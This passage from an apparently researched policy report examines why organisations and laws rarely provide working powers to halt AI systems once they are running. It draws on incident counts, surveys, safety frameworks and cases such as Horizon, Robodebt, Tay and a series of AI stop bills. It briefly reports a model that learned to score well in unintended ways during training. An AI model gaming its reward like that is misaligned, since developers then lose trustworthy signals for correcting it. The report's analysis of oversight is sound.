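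**Approval before use.** Arthur Sidney argues in Nextgov/FCW that US debates focus on whether a tool is safe, accurate or compliant enough to use, and give less attention to who can stop it afterwards. He offers no figures, but his argument is supported by Perez's survey, which found binding stop rules in only seven of forty instruments. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also deal mostly with delaying or withholding a model. Google DeepMind responds to an unacceptable risk by not releasing the model, and OpenAI commits to halting further development at its highest risk level. None of the three provides for halting a model that is already running. In the ISACA poll, 38% of respondents' organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, but only 12% had a tested shutdown process.

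It is harder to show that stop powers are missing because attention goes to approval. Robodebt had a legal check before launch, and the government went ahead despite the advice. A company may also do more than its written framework requires. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the highest risk level for cybersecurity. It continued developing the model but paused any internal work with it that did not meet stricter security controls.

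Control of an AI agent can be split among several companies. When a customer builds an agent with HubSpot's Breeze, HubSpot supplies the platform, the customer designs and runs the agent, and OpenAI supplies the model. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot cannot anticipate every use and that the customer cannot inspect the model's behaviour. Neither fully controls or sees what the other contributes. In an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives, two-thirds said they had to take responsibility for AI systems they could not realistically supervise (ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information*).

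When several firms must act together, someone also needs the authority to coordinate them. Perez gives the example of Conficker, a computer worm that spread from 2008. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage web addresses worked together voluntarily to contain it. A participant later said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do, because they'd quit".

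Split control helps to explain Horizon, but not Robodebt or OpenAI's test, where a single government or company was in charge. Putting everything in one organisation removes the need to ask another company for help, but it doesn't ensure that anyone there is willing to stop the system.

People can measure the losses from a halt, but they usually have to guess at the harm it prevented. Perez cites an estimate that the 2010 halt to deepwater drilling eliminated about 60,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast and cut drilling permits by about 71%, but no one can count the spills it may have prevented. The same concern arises with AI. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro, in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, that businesses' work could be disrupted overnight if a model suddenly became unavailable.

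Plenty of evidence indicates that organisations feel pressure to keep AI projects moving. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) describes a survey in which 87% of 3,600 business decision-makers said AI projects needed faster authorisation to stay competitive, though 91% of that group also wanted more effective approval, monitoring and control. In Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), 90% of leaders said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them. Rubrik, which supported that research, sells data recovery products.

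None of these answers shows that cost led anyone to leave out a stop power. Authorising a duty manager to halt a system costs almost nothing until the manager halts it. The cost of stopping better explains why people who could have stopped the system did not do so in Perez's 340 incidents, and why airline pilots continue with unstable landings.

The benefits office would face a queue of delayed claims if it stopped its system, but the Post Office and the Australian government would have faced little disruption. They may have had a different reason not to stop. If the Post Office had suspended the use of Horizon in court, it would have cast doubt on hundreds of convictions. If the Australian government had ended Robodebt earlier, people could have asked for their money back. The longer a faulty system has run, the more past errors an organisation admits by stopping it. This explanation is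 inferred from what the two organisations stood to lose, and it cannot account for the first months of either scheme.

Good logs may help an organisation's future opponent in court. The previous section gave direct evidence of organisations withholding damaging documents, including warnings that convicted sub-postmasters did not see and legal advice that Australian ministers kept from senators. The law sometimes protects secrecy too. California's SB 53 exempts companies' reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public records law, and officials publish only an anonymised annual summary.

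It is less clear that organisations avoid creating records to protect themselves. Many of the agencies in Brauneis and Goodman's study had never had the documents. The organisations in the Salt Labs survey could not easily trace their own agents, although they presumably wanted to. Neglect and the cost of logging probably account for more of the missing records, while self-protection accounts for more of the refusals to hand over existing ones.

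One explanation that fits all three cases is that the organization responsible for the system also judged whether there was reason to intervene. The Post Office decided whether Horizon was reliable enough to use in court, Australian departments decided what to do with advice that Robodebt was unlawful, and OpenAI's staff decided that a genuine alert did not require them to stop the test.

Legal texts provide direct evidence that the arrangement is common. In the forty instruments, Perez found only two risk triggers that do not depend on the regulated party's judgement. They are Korea's shutdown power for imminent harm to life or body and Vietnam's power over older systems that could cause serious harm. Elsewhere, an outside authority generally cannot act until someone has detected a breach. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models commit to withdrawing or recalling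 a model, if necessary, when they do not find its risks acceptable, and each signatory decides what is acceptable.

Each US agency classifies the AI systems it uses, so it can take them outside the White House safeguards for high-impact AI. In the 2025 inventory of federal AI uses, agencies counted 445 as high-impact and placed another 110 in a category called "Presumed High-Impact, But Not High-impact", according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026). Some of those 110 classifications may be correct, but in each case the agency was deciding whether it would have to do the extra work the safeguards require.

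Aviation shows that a regulated firm's own judgement need not be final. Airlines do not build their aircraft, but Perez points out that they have their own engineers and flight data, must report certain incidents, and are subject to investigators independent of both airline and manufacturer. Most organisations that use AI, by contrast, cannot inspect the model, so they rely on the provider's account of it.

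**Lawmakers and timing.** Disasters speed up rule-making. After an oil train destroyed the centre of Lac-Mégantic on 6 July 2013, Canada ordered new safeguards for parked trains on 23 July, and the US railway regulator followed on 2 August. The AI Kill Switch Act came within days of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Two more bills followed in September 2026. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the US standards agency develop standards for controlling agents, and Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced an AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September. The Senate had blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill of the same name on 16 September.

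Lawmakers sometimes act before a disaster. The United States adopted its controls on automated trading two years before Knight Capital's losses, and the EU included a stop function in the AI Act although no comparable AI disaster had occurred. The EU then postponed the rule. Attributing the delay to industry pressure is an inference. The technical standards that companies were expected to follow were unfinished, which could also explain it.

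### Do firms stop systems without being told?

A different reading of the evidence is that formal powers are missing because they are seldom needed. Among Perez's 241 stops, the commonest kind was a private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Private decision by a company or other organisation | 76 |
| Order from an agency or government | 58 |
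| Court order | 41 |
| Cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| Technical cut-off built into the system | 32 |

Companies and other private organisations often act quickly. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, after it began producing racist and antisemitic messages. Uber suspended its self-driving car tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Including 34 cut-offs by platforms and cloud providers, private organisations account for 110 stops, compared with 99 by courts and agencies.

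The true number of voluntary stops is probably higher. Perez did not count withdrawals made after the harm was complete, so he recorded no stop for the shopping mall that took its robots off patrol within days of the accident. Companies may also keep quiet about stops that nobody outside would notice. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed two steps it had not announced at the time. In February it had undone some of a model's training after finding that the model had learned to score well in unintended ways, and in April it had frozen some training environments.

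The EY survey is consistent with this. Of the organisations that had caught an agent taking an incorrect action but lacked the fullest controls, 62% said they had stopped every such action before it took effect. Managers reported this themselves, and the survey did not measure how serious the errors were.

But the same incident data suggests that voluntary action is unreliable. People stopped the system in 241 cases and left an available stop unused in 340, so they used it about 41% of the time. Unreported stops would raise that share by an unknown amount. Stopping was also easier in the cases of Tay and the Uber crash because the harm was public and everyone could see whose system had caused it.

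The faulty benefits update has neither feature. Each claimant sees one missing payment, and the pattern shows only in the office's totals. A supplier whose engineers see nothing unusual has no embarrassment to prompt it to stop the system, and most of the harm falls on people who are not its customers. When a firm does stop a system voluntarily, it also chooses what to tell outsiders and when to restart, as OpenAI did in July 2026.
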